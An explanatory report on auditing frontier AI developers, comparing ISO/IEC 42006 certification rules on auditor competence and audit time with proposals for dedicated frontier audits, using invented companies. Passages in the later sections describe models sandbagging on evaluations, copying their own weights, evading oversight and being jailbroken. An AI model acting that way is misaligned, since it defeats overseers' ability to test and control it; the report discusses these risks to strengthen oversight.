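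The review also shows how much an AAL-1 auditor takes on trust. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, but managed to interview only one. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model. METR's own measurements of the models' abilities came from earlier work. Anthropic reviewed the text under a non-disclosure agreement before it was published, but made no changes.

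For a later, similar review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also ran a pilot with several companies, which had no right to approve the resulting industry-level publication, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR considers that a meaningful improvement, but says it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

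### Who would approve the auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at organisations dedicated to assessing the safety of frontier AI. To increase that number without lowering quality, they propose a tiered accreditation programme. The first tier would establish basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity, information security or alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). An organisation could gain accreditation based on its qualified staff and its quality management. People without credentials could still do limited technical work, much as a technical expert can advise a certification team without acting as an auditor. Brundage and colleagues especially want to recruit academics, many of whom already have the technical skills.

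The proposed "auditor of auditors" would supervise all this. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and disciplines them. An AI version could repeat an audit with a second team to see whether the findings held up. It could also fine auditors and withdraw their credentials. Government would have the final say on its standards, but the body would stay outside the civil service so that it could pay competitive salaries and change its methods quickly. Several governments could appoint board members, and many of those members would come from outside AI and auditing, to keep any one government or industry from capturing the body.

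The PCAOB is only a partly reassuring model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that its inspectors have repeatedly found financial auditors ticking boxes and paying too little attention to detail. A board for AI with real powers would also need legislation. Until then, Brundage and colleagues would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers.

Accreditation bodies such as UKAS and ANAB already oversee the auditors who certify companies to ISO standards. Brundage and colleagues make a strong case for what a frontier audit should include, but they give no reason why an accreditation body could not oversee the people who carry it out. They discuss neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 42006. They mention the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 as an example of certification that obliges companies to maintain their controls, and they cite ISO/IEC 17029 on verifying claims. In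 a passage on product testing, they note that accreditation bodies can attest to the competence of laboratories.

### Accountants or governments

Shea Brown of BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms and certifies auditors, thinks much of what others propose to build is unnecessary. Brown (2026) argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that accountants already have suitable rules in ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information. Under it, an independent practitioner gathers evidence about a defined subject, compares it with stated criteria and gives an opinion. The standard offers two levels of confidence: reasonable assurance, where the practitioner states a positive opinion, and limited assurance, where they report only whether they came across anything to suggest that the claims are materially wrong.

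The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A claim that the safeguards stop at least 99% of a specified set of attacks might qualify, but "the model is safe" would not.

Brown draws on the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled the audit rules on ISAE 3000, an approach BABL AI had lobbied for. Large accounting firms could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk process and followed it, but they struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved because few established criteria existed and each firm had to develop its own. Brown concludes that the AI field should write criteria and leave the rules on independence, evidence and reporting to the existing auditing profession. ISO/IEC 42001 certification would continue alongside these audits.

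Brown is persuasive about duplication, since Brundage and colleagues themselves borrow heavily from financial auditing and equate AAL-2 with reasonable assurance. But ISAE 3000 does not supply auditors who understand frontier models. Brown agrees that the people best placed to assess AI systems often lack assurance training, and that assurance practitioners often lack the technical knowledge.

Others think governments should judge instead. A state can compel a company to open its records, while a private auditor has to negotiate for access. The state may also hold secret intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, and it does not depend on the developer's fee. Private auditors also have no mandate to decide how much risk of mass death a society should accept, which is a political question.

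Brundage and colleagues reply that most governments struggle to recruit enough experts and to keep up with the technology. They also worry that a government that wrote the rules, enforced them and carried out the audits would hold too much power. They prefer private auditors under public oversight, as in finance. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent or misleading audits.

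Their own figures weaken their point about recruitment. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR has between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. At least one government has therefore assembled more expertise than the private organisations that might replace it. The argument about concentrated power holds even if other governments build similar teams, but it applies to conducting audits, not to setting the acceptable level of risk.

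### Licences from US states

Several US states have considered officially recognising private AI auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). California's governor signed SB 813 in September 2026, and its sponsor calls it the first law of its kind in the country (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state agency in charge has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs. Developers do not have to hire one. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also align its criteria with existing audit and assurance standards where practicable, which could leave room for accredited certifiers. CIO Dive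 reported that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

Other states have gone less far. A bill in the Virginia General Assembly would have had a state agency license IVOs, but the act that passed only ordered a study of the idea, due by 1 November 2026. Lawmakers introduced licensing bills in Ohio (Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*) and Minnesota (LegiPlex's *Minnesota Senate Bill SF4636* (2026)), neither of which was among the enacted laws that the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed in early August. In Congress, a discussion draft of June 2026 would require large developers to undergo audits by state-licensed IVOs twice a year, according to the software vendor Airia's *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit?*

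### Where the two camps part

Supporters of accredited certification and supporters of separate frontier auditors agree that auditors should be independent, that their fees should not depend on their findings, and that somebody should check the auditors. They disagree on six points.

- Competence. ISO/IEC 42006 asks each auditor for at least a year of AI-related work. Brundage and colleagues want deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with further specialists for subjects such as biological weapons.
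- Time. Certifiers calculate a number of auditor days and return once a year. A frontier audit would take weeks at the lowest level and never really end at the highest.
- Scope and access. A certifier audits the management system within the scope on the certificate. Frontier auditors would want to consider the whole company, including models that it has not released, and to test the models themselves.
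- Payment. The client pays the certifier. Brundage and colleagues would allow developers to pay for audits at the two lower levels but not from AAL-3 upwards, and they wanted progress towards other arrangements by the end of 2026.
- Oversight of the auditor. Certification has national accreditation bodies that recognise one another's work. The other camp wants a new board with government backing and the power to impose fines, which no legislature has yet created.
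- Track record. Accredited certification has decades of experience in other fields. Frontier auditing has a few pilots, most of them with companies that volunteered. Neither has yet shown that its auditors can tell a safe frontier developer from a dangerous one.

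## What auditors must know, and whether it is enough

Clause 7 of ISO/IEC 42006 contains the standard's rules on competence, which apply to auditors, the people who choose the audit team and those who approve its report. One requirement is a year of AI-related work, which sounds like thin preparation for auditing a frontier developer, but some of the other requirements are stricter when the client's work is more complex.

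### Becoming an auditor

A certification body has to make sure that every AIMS auditor it selects meets five criteria, which NABCB reproduces in full:

- a university-level education, or professional training at an equivalent level
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that included AIMS audits and audit management
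- at least ten days of auditing management systems, or three such audits covering both stages, within the last five years and under a more experienced auditor
- continuing professional development that keeps the auditor's knowledge of AI and auditing current.

The criteria are easier to meet than they look. The degree can be in any subject. The standard does not define work "related to AI systems", so a year of reviewing chatbot contracts might count as much as a year of training models. It is also unclear whether the year of AI work can fall within the four years of other experience. The training amounts to three working days. The earlier audits need not involve AI, since the standard gives ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits as suitable examples.

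A team leader must also have taken part in every stage of at least three management-system audits, from planning to the formal report, under an auditor who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few auditors can have had that much ISO/IEC 42001 experience when the standard appeared, so a transition rule accepts three ISO/IEC 27001 audits instead. The rule lasts for up to two years after the year of publication, which was 2025, so on a literal reading it applies until the end of 2027. Until then, the leader of a frontier developer's audit may have learned the role entirely on information-security audits. Information security is probably the closest established field, but auditors trained in it will tend to check for stolen data before they check for badly designed experiments.

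### Knowledge that one member can hold for the whole team

Beyond these entry criteria, ISO/IEC 42006 specifies subjects that every auditor must know and others that at least one member of the audit team must know.

| Subject | Every auditor | The team collectively |
|---|---|---|
| AI | General concepts, terminology and the AI life cycle | Algorithms, data science and methods such as machine learning |
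| Auditing | Principles of auditing, management systems, and how to evaluate an AIMS | Technical aspects of the activity under audit |
| Rules | ISO/IEC 42001 and any certification scheme in use | All the Annex A controls and their implementation; legal obligations for AI |
| Risk | Generic risks in the client's business sector | Risk management, risk and impact assessment, data quality, bias and, if applicable, information security |
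| The client | Sector terminology, technologies and practices; AI governance roles | Good practice on trustworthy AI in the industry; software development; how the client's structure affects its AIMS |
| Incidents | No specific requirement | Tracing signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the AIMS |

The reason given in the standard is that one person may not have all these competences. Practitioners seem to agree. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit. The interviewees wanted technical, legal and risk-management knowledge on every assurance job, and preferred a team of specialists to generalists who knew a little of each.

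Still, most of the knowledge needed to judge the quality of a risk assessment is in the right-hand column, so only one team member needs to have it. A team of three might have a single member who understands machine learning. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the team leader to consider competence when dividing up the work, but that member can't attend every interview, and the other two may not notice when an answer needs a technical follow-up question.

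The requirement on incidents comes closest to safety investigation. If the hiring software of Halden Recruit, the invented company, had rejected nearly all applicants over 50, the audit team should be able to trace the problem back to, say, an impact assessment that ignored age. This skill depends on having signs of harm to follow, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, an auditor would have to find the weakness in advance.

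### Who picks the team and who decides

The people who review the audit report need at least as much knowledge as the auditors. They must know the subjects in both columns, meet the same five entry criteria, and be able to tell whether the team's evidence supports its findings.

The person who then makes the certification decision may know much less. A note in the standard exempts this person from the requirements for work experience, 24 hours of training, audit experience and continuing development, which leaves only the requirement for university-level education. The exemption applies only if a different employee has reviewed the report, and anyone who does both jobs must meet the reviewer's criteria. Presumably, the decision-maker can rely on a competent reviewer's examination of the technical content and check that everything is in order. ISO/IEC 17021-1 still requires the decision-maker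 to understand the standard and be able to evaluate audit results.

This division of labour is common and works well enough when the findings are clear, but less well when a developer disputes one. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the team refers unresolved disagreements to the certification body, and the person who makes the final decision may be unable to judge independently who is right about, for example, the strength of a safeguard.

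Reviewing the client's application and selecting the team may matter more, though this job has the lightest technical requirements. According to a table in the final draft of the standard, reproduced by iTeh Standards, the application reviewer must know the standard, AI law, basic AI concepts and the generic risks of the client's sector. Unlike the auditors and the report reviewers, the application reviewer does not need to know about the client's products and processes, a category that includes machine learning. Someone with only the required knowledge could easily fail to see that a frontier developer's audit needs a specialist in testing models. The certification body could still catch the mistake after stage 1, when it must confirm that the stage 2 team is competent.

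### Outside experts

A certification body can contract with individual external auditors, who must meet the same criteria as its own auditors. It can also bring in technical experts, for whom there are no fixed entry criteria. ISO/IEC 17021-1 leaves their selection to the needs of each audit, so a virologist with no experience in information technology could join a team. External auditors and technical experts must both sign an agreement covering confidentiality and impartiality, and disclose any relationship with the client.

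A technical expert advises and may not act as an auditor. An auditor has to accompany the expert during the audit and direct the work, and the certification body and the client must agree on the expert's role beforehand. Suppose the virologist thinks a developer's test for biological-weapon skills is too easy. The virologist can explain why, but an auditor has to decide whether this is a nonconformity, and against which requirement. If none of the auditors understands the explanation, they have to either take it on trust or leave it out.

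ISO/IEC 17021-1 generally allows a certification body to outsource some of its work to another organisation, but ISO/IEC 42006 forbids this for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The ban does not cover individuals, even those employed elsewhere. A certifier could hire a METR researcher under a personal contract, for example, but could not hire METR to carry out part of the audit. The rule is presumably meant to keep the work with the organisation whose competence the accreditation body has assessed.

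Brundage and colleagues recommend almost the opposite for frontier audits. They expect few organisations to have all the necessary skills in the near to medium term, so they would have a lead auditor subcontract to specialist firms or form a consortium with them, while remaining responsible for the whole audit. This seems better suited to testing frontier models, which may take a group of people with their own software and computing power. Nothing prevents the developer from commissioning the specialists itself and showing their report to a certifier's auditors. This partly solves the problem for the certifier, but it lets the developer choose the specialists and the questions.

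### A team for a frontier developer

Pellow AI is an invented company that builds one of the world's most capable general-purpose models. In January 2027 it applies for a certificate covering the model's development and its sale as a service. The certification body assigns three auditors to the audit.

The team leader has a computing degree and eight years in corporate IT, including a final year writing a bank's rules for using chatbots. The leader's three qualifying audits were all for ISO/IEC 27001, as the transition rule allows. The second auditor was a data protection officer for four years, then advised companies on AI law for a year, and has spent ten days auditing quality systems. The third is a data scientist who built sales forecasts and a customer-service chatbot for a retailer, and has taken part in three audits as a trainee. All three have done the training and hold an AIMS qualification.

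This team could formally satisfy ISO/IEC 42006. The leader covers information security, the second auditor covers law and impact assessment, and the data scientist covers machine learning, data quality and bias. Pellow's business sector is AI development, so all three should also know the sector's main risks, which plausibly include catastrophic ones. They have read about models that might help people make weapons or might escape human control, but none has tested a model for such abilities or tried to break a safeguard, and none knows any biology. The certification body could add a technical expert, but no clause of the standard mentions these skills.

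The auditors would be reasonably well prepared for some of the work. Every auditor has to understand AI governance roles, and the team has to understand how a company's structure affects its management system. They could find out who at Pellow has the authority to stop a launch and whether that person saw the test results, but four other tasks would be harder.

### Four tasks beside the required knowledge

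For these tasks, the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is a useful yardstick. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

**Judging tests for dangerous capabilities.** Suppose Pellow's report concludes that its model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons. An informed reader would want to know whether the testers used a version without the usual refusals, gave it the tools an attacker would have and trained it further on relevant material, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits developers to draw out at least as much of a model's capability as the people who might misuse it could. The data scientist on the audit team might notice a small sample,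 but would be less likely to know what the testers should have tried.

**Judging the strength of safeguards.** Under the Code, developers have to test safeguards against deliberate attack. Attackers may use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, or retrain the model to remove the refusals. Developers also have to consider how likely a safeguard is to become less effective. An auditor looking at a record of 500 failed attacks has to judge whether the attacks were good ones. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit team to know the controls in Annex A and their implementation, but not how to attack a language model.

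**Judging the security of model weights.** The auditors' existing knowledge helps most here. The Code lists measures that the team leader would recognise from other audits, such as a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, and limits on who has access. Other measures are less familiar. The Code treats AI models as possible insider threats, so developers have to isolate a model to reduce the risk that it copies its own weights elsewhere. The Code also defines one kind of outside attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Judging whether Pellow could withstand such a group takes experience of serious attacks, and a hostile government could spend far more.

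Auditors need to know that a model may recognise an evaluation and deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability being tested or that it is hiding it. An auditor who has never heard of sandbagging would probably accept a reassuring score at face value. The Code requires testers to minimise this risk and suggests measures such as inspecting the model's outputs in detail and measuring its ability to evade oversight. Brundage and colleagues add the related problem of models that have seen the test during training. They suggest planting recognisable marker data in the questions so that testers can later detect whether a developer has trained on them.

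| Task | What ISO/IEC 42006 names | What the certifier could add | What nothing explicitly requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test design | Risk assessment and machine learning in general | Experience of designing capability tests; a biology expert | Ability to tell a strong test from a weak one |
| Safeguards | Annex A controls | Experience of attacking language models | Ability to judge how hard the attackers tried |
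| Weight security | Information security, "if applicable" | Experience of simulated attacks on AI developers | Ability to judge defences against states or the model itself |
| Suspicious models | Nothing specific | Research experience with sandbagging | Awareness that a model may behave differently under test |

Weight security is the only one of the four tasks that ISO/IEC 42006 comes close to naming. A certifier could add its own competence criteria for test design, safeguards and sandbagging, but nothing in the standard would prompt it to add them for sandbagging.

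The Code sets higher qualifications for the people who test models. It lists as indications of expertise a doctorate or equivalent research experience relevant to the risk, the development of a recognised test for it, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. The comparison is a little unfair because these people run the tests and an auditor only has to judge whether they were run well, but that judgement still requires some of the same knowledge. The Code also appears to provide for a shortage of qualified people. A developer may go without outside evaluators if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

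### Certificates for auditors

ISO/IEC 42006 includes "recognized AIMS-specific qualifications" in the evidence that a certifier must hold for each auditor, but does not specify who has to recognise them. One possibility is to rely on bodies accredited to certify people under ISO/IEC 17024. ANAB has accredited one such body, TRECCERT, to issue ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor certificates. TRECCERT says its scheme is the first of its kind in the world to be accredited this way. Candidates can complete the whole programme online under remote supervision, at a standard price of €699.

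ISO/IEC 17024 requires a body that certifies people to base its assessment on an analysis of the job, develop reliable examinations and make holders renew their certificates. This gives a certifier of management systems some assurance that a candidate knows how to audit an AIMS. But an examination can be valid for that job without showing whether someone can evaluate a test for biological-weapon skills, because ordinary AIMS auditors rarely need to.

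The AIQI Consortium's free *ISO/IEC 42006 Course*, which UKAS hosts, teaches the standard's requirements to auditors, report reviewers, decision-makers and accreditation bodies' assessors. It should help certifiers apply those requirements consistently.

Nearly all the people Groves and colleagues interviewed saw benefits in some form of certification or accreditation for the profession. They disagreed about who should provide it, and many proposed their own organisations. They also saw several risks. Experts with established reputations have little reason to sit an examination, so a certificate might become a sign that its holder is a beginner. Clients may be unable to tell a rigorous certificate from a meaningless one. Someone with a general certificate might also feel qualified to assess a specialised system and wrongly approve it as safe.

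The pace of change makes this worse for frontier AI. One interviewee estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents, which act with some autonomy, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that impression is even roughly right, an auditor who learned to assess chatbots would need to learn mostly new methods to assess agents. Groves and colleagues recommend modular certificates with separate tracks for subjects such as technical testing, law and risk management, as well as specialised university courses on subjects such as chemical and biological risks. They point to toxicology, where professionals have to recertify every five years, though that interval would be far too long for frontier AI.

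### The reply that the rules are only a minimum

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42006 can object that the Pellow team is a caricature. ISO says the standard sets "minimum requirements for personnel competence", and no sensible certifier would send a team that only met the minimum to a frontier developer. Beyond this minimum, Clause 7 requires certifiers to define the knowledge and skills needed for each client's "technical area", meaning the field of AI, its application or both. Auditing a hospital's diagnostic software therefore requires different people from auditing a shop's stock forecasts. A certifier that lacks the right people for a client should turn the work down.

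The best support for this reply is the requirement that someone on the team can apply knowledge of the "technical aspects of the activity to be audited". If Pellow's management system includes testing for dangerous capabilities, that testing is arguably one of the activities to be audited, and a team with nobody who understands it would not meet the requirement. On this reading, the standard already implicitly requires much of the missing expertise. A certification scheme for frontier developers could remove any doubt by requiring that expertise explicitly, because clause 7 makes any additional competence criteria in a scheme binding.

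Without such a scheme, the certifier decides how broadly to define the activity and the technical area. The standard's examples of technical areas include natural language processing, fraud detection and retail. A certifier could put Pellow's model under natural language processing, along with a program that sorts customer emails, and set its criteria to match. Whether an accreditation body would object depends on how much its own assessors know. The rules can therefore require more of auditors when a client is unusual, but only if someone at the certifier recognises how unusual the client is. The person who reviews the application needs only an outline knowledge of AI.

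The gap may be easier to close by training AI researchers as auditors than by training auditors in AI. A researcher with a degree and five years' experience of testing frontier models probably has the education and work experience that ISO/IEC 42006 requires. The researcher would still need a recognised qualification, three days of training and about two working weeks of supervised auditing, spread over at least two audits. An information-security auditor would need far more than that to become an expert on dangerous capabilities. A certifier that recruited a few such researchers would have auditors who could make findings themselves, rather than experts who could only advise. But it would have to persuade them to spend part of their time checking internal audits and management reviews instead of testing models, which very few people can do.

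## How much time an audit gets

The length of an audit limits how much even a team of former AI researchers can examine. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 sets out how certifiers calculate audit time, and Annex B gives optional worked examples. A draft from the Japanese Standards Association (JSA), *ＡＩマネジメントシステムの審査及び認証を提供する機関に対する要求事項*, translates both annexes in full. The final version, JSA's *AI マネジメントシステムの審査及び認証を提供する機関に対する要求事項* (2026), adopts ISO/IEC 42006 as a Japanese standard without technical changes.

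### From headcount to auditor days

The annex measures time in auditor days, each of which is eight hours of one auditor's work. A bigger team finishes sooner but gets no more time in total. To set the time for a first audit, the certifier follows five steps:

1. Count the people under the client's control who are involved in the AI life cycle, on all shifts. Contract staff who have to follow the AI management system count, and external service providers do not. Part-timers count in proportion to their hours.
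2. Identify the client's role: AI producer, AI provider, AI user, or several of these.
3. Read the number of days from a table.
4. Adjust the number for the complexity of the client's AI management system.
5. Record the calculation and the reasons for any deviation from it.

The table has 22 headcount bands. These are the first eight and three of the larger ones:

| People in the AI life cycle | Producer | Provider or user | Several roles |
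|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 66–85 | 11 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |
| 426–625 | 16.5 | 11 | 22 |
| 2,676–3,450 | 23 | 15.5 | 30.5 |
| 8,501–10,700 | 28 | 18.5 | 37.5 |

Sensiba, a firm that sells services in this field, has published the first eight rows in English, and its figures match the Japanese text. It describes a producer as responsible for the whole life cycle, from design to deployment. It puts "AI developer" in the same column as provider, while the Japanese table lists only providers there. The difference matters little for a frontier developer that builds a model and sells access to it, because a company with several roles belongs in the last column.

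Deciding whom to count matters more. Halden Recruit, the invented hiring-software company, has 150 employees and two roles. If it counts only the 45 people who build, test and monitor its product, it gets 11.5 auditor days. If it counts everyone, it gets 17.5, about 50% more, for the same product with the same risks. Sensiba advises companies to include the IT and cybersecurity teams that support the management system, and to consider legal and human resources staff. It would also include third-party vendors, which seems to conflict with the standard's exclusion of external service providers.

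In an example in Annex B, an employer with 10,500 staff uses an AI system to track the working hours and efficiency of all of them, but the certifier finds that only 427 are involved in the AI life cycle. The table gives this company 11 days of audit time as an AI user. It would have given 18.5 days if everyone the system tracks had counted.

Audit time rises much more slowly than headcount. A client with several roles gets 6.5 days of audit if it has 10 people and 17.5 days if it has 175, so the days rise less than threefold while headcount rises more than seventeenfold. Over the whole table, headcount rises more than a thousandfold and the days less than sixfold. This gives about five hours of audit per person in a company of ten, and under two minutes per person in a company of 10,700. The pattern is reasonable because a large company still has one AI policy and one top management, and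 auditors can sample the rest. But the method relies on headcount being a fair guide to how much there is to examine.

### Adjusting for complexity

A certifier may not use the table's figure on its own. It must consider how many legal or regulatory frameworks apply, how many AI systems the management system covers, and how many of those are high-risk or serve a sensitive purpose, such as health or safety. It must also consider the number of contracts with third parties and the number of controls in the statement of applicability. Annex A adds that the certifier must consider the systems' actual effects on the health and safety of individuals, groups and societies, and that this requires extra time.

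Annex B offers two ways of turning these factors into days. One adds a set amount for each:

| Factor | Extra auditor days |
|---|---|
| Each regulatory framework after the first | 1 |
| Each AI system after the fifth | 1 to 2 |
| Each further type of AI system | 0.5 to 1 |
| Each high-risk system or further system with a sensitive purpose | 0.5 to 2 |
| Each third-party contract after the fifth | 0.1, up to 2 in total |
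| Each control beyond ISO/IEC 42001's own list | 0.1, up to 2 in total |

In one of the worked examples, a medical device company has five people in the AI life cycle and several roles, so it starts at 6.5 days. It works under three regulatory frameworks (2 extra days), uses a second, complex type of AI (1 day), and has eight outside contracts (0.3) and five additional controls (0.5), for a total of 10.3 days. The example classes the company's image-recognition system as high-risk but adds no time for that because there is only one sensitive purpose. Another example implies that a system that is itself high-risk would need extra time, so a certifier could cite one example for adding time and the other for not adding it.

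The other method scores the client's business and its AI systems separately, and the two scores together determine a percentage change in audit time, from a 30% cut to a 100% increase. In the example, a producer with 125 people starts at 12 days, and an increase of 10% to 50% brings the total to between 13.2 and 18 days. The certifier chooses within that range. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body and also a certifier, describes a method of this kind and promises to explain the calculation to clients.

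Other management-system standards handle risk more directly. IAF's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023) also starts from headcount, though it does not apply to AI. For quality systems, it then sorts clients into three categories by how much harm a failure of their product could do. High-risk activities such as nuclear power and medicine normally need more audit time than average.

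### The audits in later years

Surveillance audits should take about a third as long each year as the initial audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* gives the same share. A renewal audit should take at least two-thirds of the time a new initial audit would need at that point. If Halden's initial audit took 17.5 days, it would get about six days in each of the next two years and at least 11.7 at renewal. The certifier must add time to a surveillance audit to examine changes.

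Annex A also requires the certifier to agree with the client on additional surveillance between these audits if the client's management system covers high-risk AI or AI with a sensitive purpose. They can agree on indicators that the client will report, and when an indicator shows a relevant change, the certifier must assess whether to do more. This rule would apply to Halden because its product affects people's rights, and the agreement could make replacing its ranking model one of the triggers for that assessment. A frontier developer and its certifier could choose a new model's results on dangerous-capability tests as an indicator. But the annex lets the two parties choose the indicators, and a certifier that knows little about such tests may not think to ask for them.

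Extending a certificate to something new requires an additional calculation of audit time, based on the people and complexity that the extension adds. The minimum is half an auditor day if the certifier combines the work with a scheduled audit, and one day otherwise. If a developer's certificate names one model and the same staff then build a second, the extension adds no people, so most of the extra time would have to come from the adjustments.

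### When the risk lies in one model

Pellow AI, the invented frontier developer, has 3,000 people working in the AI life cycle and acts in several roles, so the table sets its audit time at 30.5 auditor days. Its gravest risks come from one model and from the decisions of perhaps a dozen people about how to test, protect and release it. The table would add no time if Pellow replaced that model with one that could help design a pandemic virus, but it would add four days if Pellow hired another 3,000 engineers to build routine office software.

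The adjustments correct this only in part. Under the first method in Annex B, one high-risk system adds at most two days, unless the certifier documents a reason to add more. The second method can double the time, but only in the top band, which a developer like Pellow can't reach. The score for AI systems is the sum of three marks from 1 to 3: one for the number of systems relative to the company's size, one for how sensitive their purposes are, and one for dependence on suppliers. Pellow has a single model, so it gets 1 for the number of systems and can score at most 7 in total, while the top band starts at 8. Its audit time can therefore rise by at most 50%, to about 46 days. A company of the same size with many products with moderately sensitive purposes could get 61 days.

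Headcount is a rough measure, so IAF's rules for quality and environmental audits let a certifier count fewer people where many do repetitive work, as in a call centre. Pellow would need the opposite adjustment, with extra weight for the few people whose decisions matter most, but Annex A doesn't include one.

The 30.5 days include planning, writing the report and discussion within the team, but at least 70% of the time should normally go on the audit itself, in person or remotely. At 70%, Pellow's three auditors would have about 21 auditor days, or seven working days together. They have to cover every clause of ISO/IEC 42001 and the applicable controls, including routine matters such as staff training and document control. If they gave a third of the time to dangerous-capability tests, safeguards, weight security, internal use of models and the authority to stop a project, each subject would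 get less than one and a half auditor days.

That may be enough time to check authority to stop, by interviewing the main decision-makers and reading the records of the latest launch. It is very little time to check capability tests, where an auditor might need several days just to understand how the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at their lowest assurance level to take a few weeks to a few months for one system. That is elapsed time, not labour, but three people working full-time for six weeks would use 90 auditor days, about three times Pellow's unadjusted allowance. Certification auditors need less time in one respect, because they check other people's tests rather than run their own.

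### Whether an expert's time counts

Pellow's certifier could bring in specialists, but the two standards, as they appear in NABCB's form, seem to conflict on how to count their time. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, time spent by anyone not acting as an auditor, including technical experts, does not count towards the audit's duration. The figures in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006, however, cover on-site work by the auditors and any technical experts who join them.

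Suppose a virologist and a specialist in breaking safeguards each spend five days at Pellow. If their time counts towards the 30.5 days, only 20.5 remain for the auditors. If it doesn't, the auditors keep all 30.5 and the audit grows to 40.5 days of paid work.

The second reading, which leaves technical experts out of the count, is probably right. ISO/IEC 42006 applies the older standard's rules on audit time alongside its own, and leaving experts out satisfies both. IAF seems to take the same view for other standards, since it remarks that a day with a lead auditor and a technical expert is more effective than a day with the auditor alone. But under this reading, experts add to the price of an audit without reducing the auditor time required. They also take up auditors' time, because an auditor has to accompany them. A certifier that wants to keep its quote low therefore has a reason to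 do without experts, or to adopt the first reading and send fewer auditors.

### A minimum and the pressure on it

One answer to much of this criticism is that Annex A's figures are a minimum. According to JSA's text, certifiers should treat the total, including adjustments, as the least time an audit needs. They must also give the team "sufficient time to perform all activities" of the audit, whatever the table's figure. They can add time after stage 1 if the client proves more complex than expected, and they must schedule extra time when they need it to evaluate corrections of nonconformities. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to record a justification for the length of every audit and forbids them to let commercial pressure compromise their impartiality. A certifier that concluded Pellow needed 100 days would be free to require them.

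A certifier that quotes more days would also have to win the contract. Pellow might receive quotes of 35 and 100 auditor days from two accredited certifiers for the same certificate. The certifier quoting 35 days can show a calculation that follows Annex B line by line, while the other has to defend its own judgement that a single model needs nearly three times as many days. Because "sufficient" doesn't specify a number of days, the lower quote is easier to justify to the client and probably to an accreditation body.

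Some of the rules seem intended to resist pressure to shorten audits. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers from doing preparatory work that would justify a shorter certification audit, and IAF forbids them from reducing the number of audit days by planning longer days. Sensiba tells clients that headcount affects the cost of an audit, and warns that including roles with no bearing on the management system can increase both time and cost. This advice is sound, but a company that wants a cheap audit could use it to argue for a low headcount.

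None of this proves that certifiers of AI management systems compete by cutting time, and a frontier developer may be an unusual customer. It spends so much on computing power that the fee for another 65 auditor days would be trivial, and it might prefer a certifier with a reputation for thoroughness. The greater burden on Pellow would be 65 more days of its best engineers answering questions and outsiders reading its secrets. Under these rules, a developer could choose a thorough audit or get the same certificate in about a third of the time.

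## What the audit examines and what a certificate says

ISO/IEC 42006 sets three audit objectives, which NABCB reproduces, and they are the same whether Pellow's audit takes 35 auditor days or 100. The auditors must determine whether the AI management system is effective, make sure that the client has identified the controls it needs based on its risk assessment, and determine whether the client has achieved the objectives it set for the system.

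ISO/IEC 17021-1 adds general objectives, such as determining whether the management system can ensure that the client meets its legal and contractual obligations. A note says that this is not a legal compliance audit. For example, Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it meets SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. An auditor could check that Anthropic follows such a framework, but would not rule on whether the company had broken the law.

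### Measuring a company against its own documents

Auditors compare their evidence with the audit criteria, which are the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 and the processes and documents that the client has developed for its management system. They check whether Pellow met the objectives it set, which could be to finish every dangerous-capability test before a launch or only to train 90% of its staff in responsible AI. They have to tell the client about any inconsistency between its policy, objectives and targets, so they should at least comment on an ambitious policy with trivial objectives.

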